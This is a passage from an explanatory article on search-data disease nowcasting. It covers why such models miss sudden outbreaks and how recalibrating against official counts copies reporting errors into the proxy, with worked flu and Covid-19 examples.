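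Sudden outbreaks are a particular problem because a model that stays close to recent official figures tends to treat an abrupt jump in searches as noise. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their models are poor at detecting abrupt changes in dengue. Lyu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Covid-19 forecasts that warned decision-makers not to rely on such models to predict rapid changes in trend. In October 2026 the CDC introduced a tool that it says can predict flu peaks up to three weeks early, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). The 2026–27 season should give some indication of whether it can.

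Finally, correcting a proxy against the official figure copies that figure's errors into the proxy. Suppose the official flu rate rises from 4% to 5% at Christmas only because fewer people make routine appointments, while the search estimate correctly stays at 4%. The crude correction from the start of this section would multiply the next week's search estimate by 1.25, turning a correct 4% into 5%. Something like this may have happened in Germany, where the Christmas break made some models' nowcasts too high in early January.

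A lasting fault in the case counts is harder to notice. If home tests halve the number of reported Covid-19 cases per infection, recalibration gradually halves the weight on searches as well, until the search-based estimate matches the reported count again. This removes the disagreement that might have alerted someone to the missing cases. Operators can avoid this by keeping a copy of the proxy with its old weights and comparing it with the recalibrated one.
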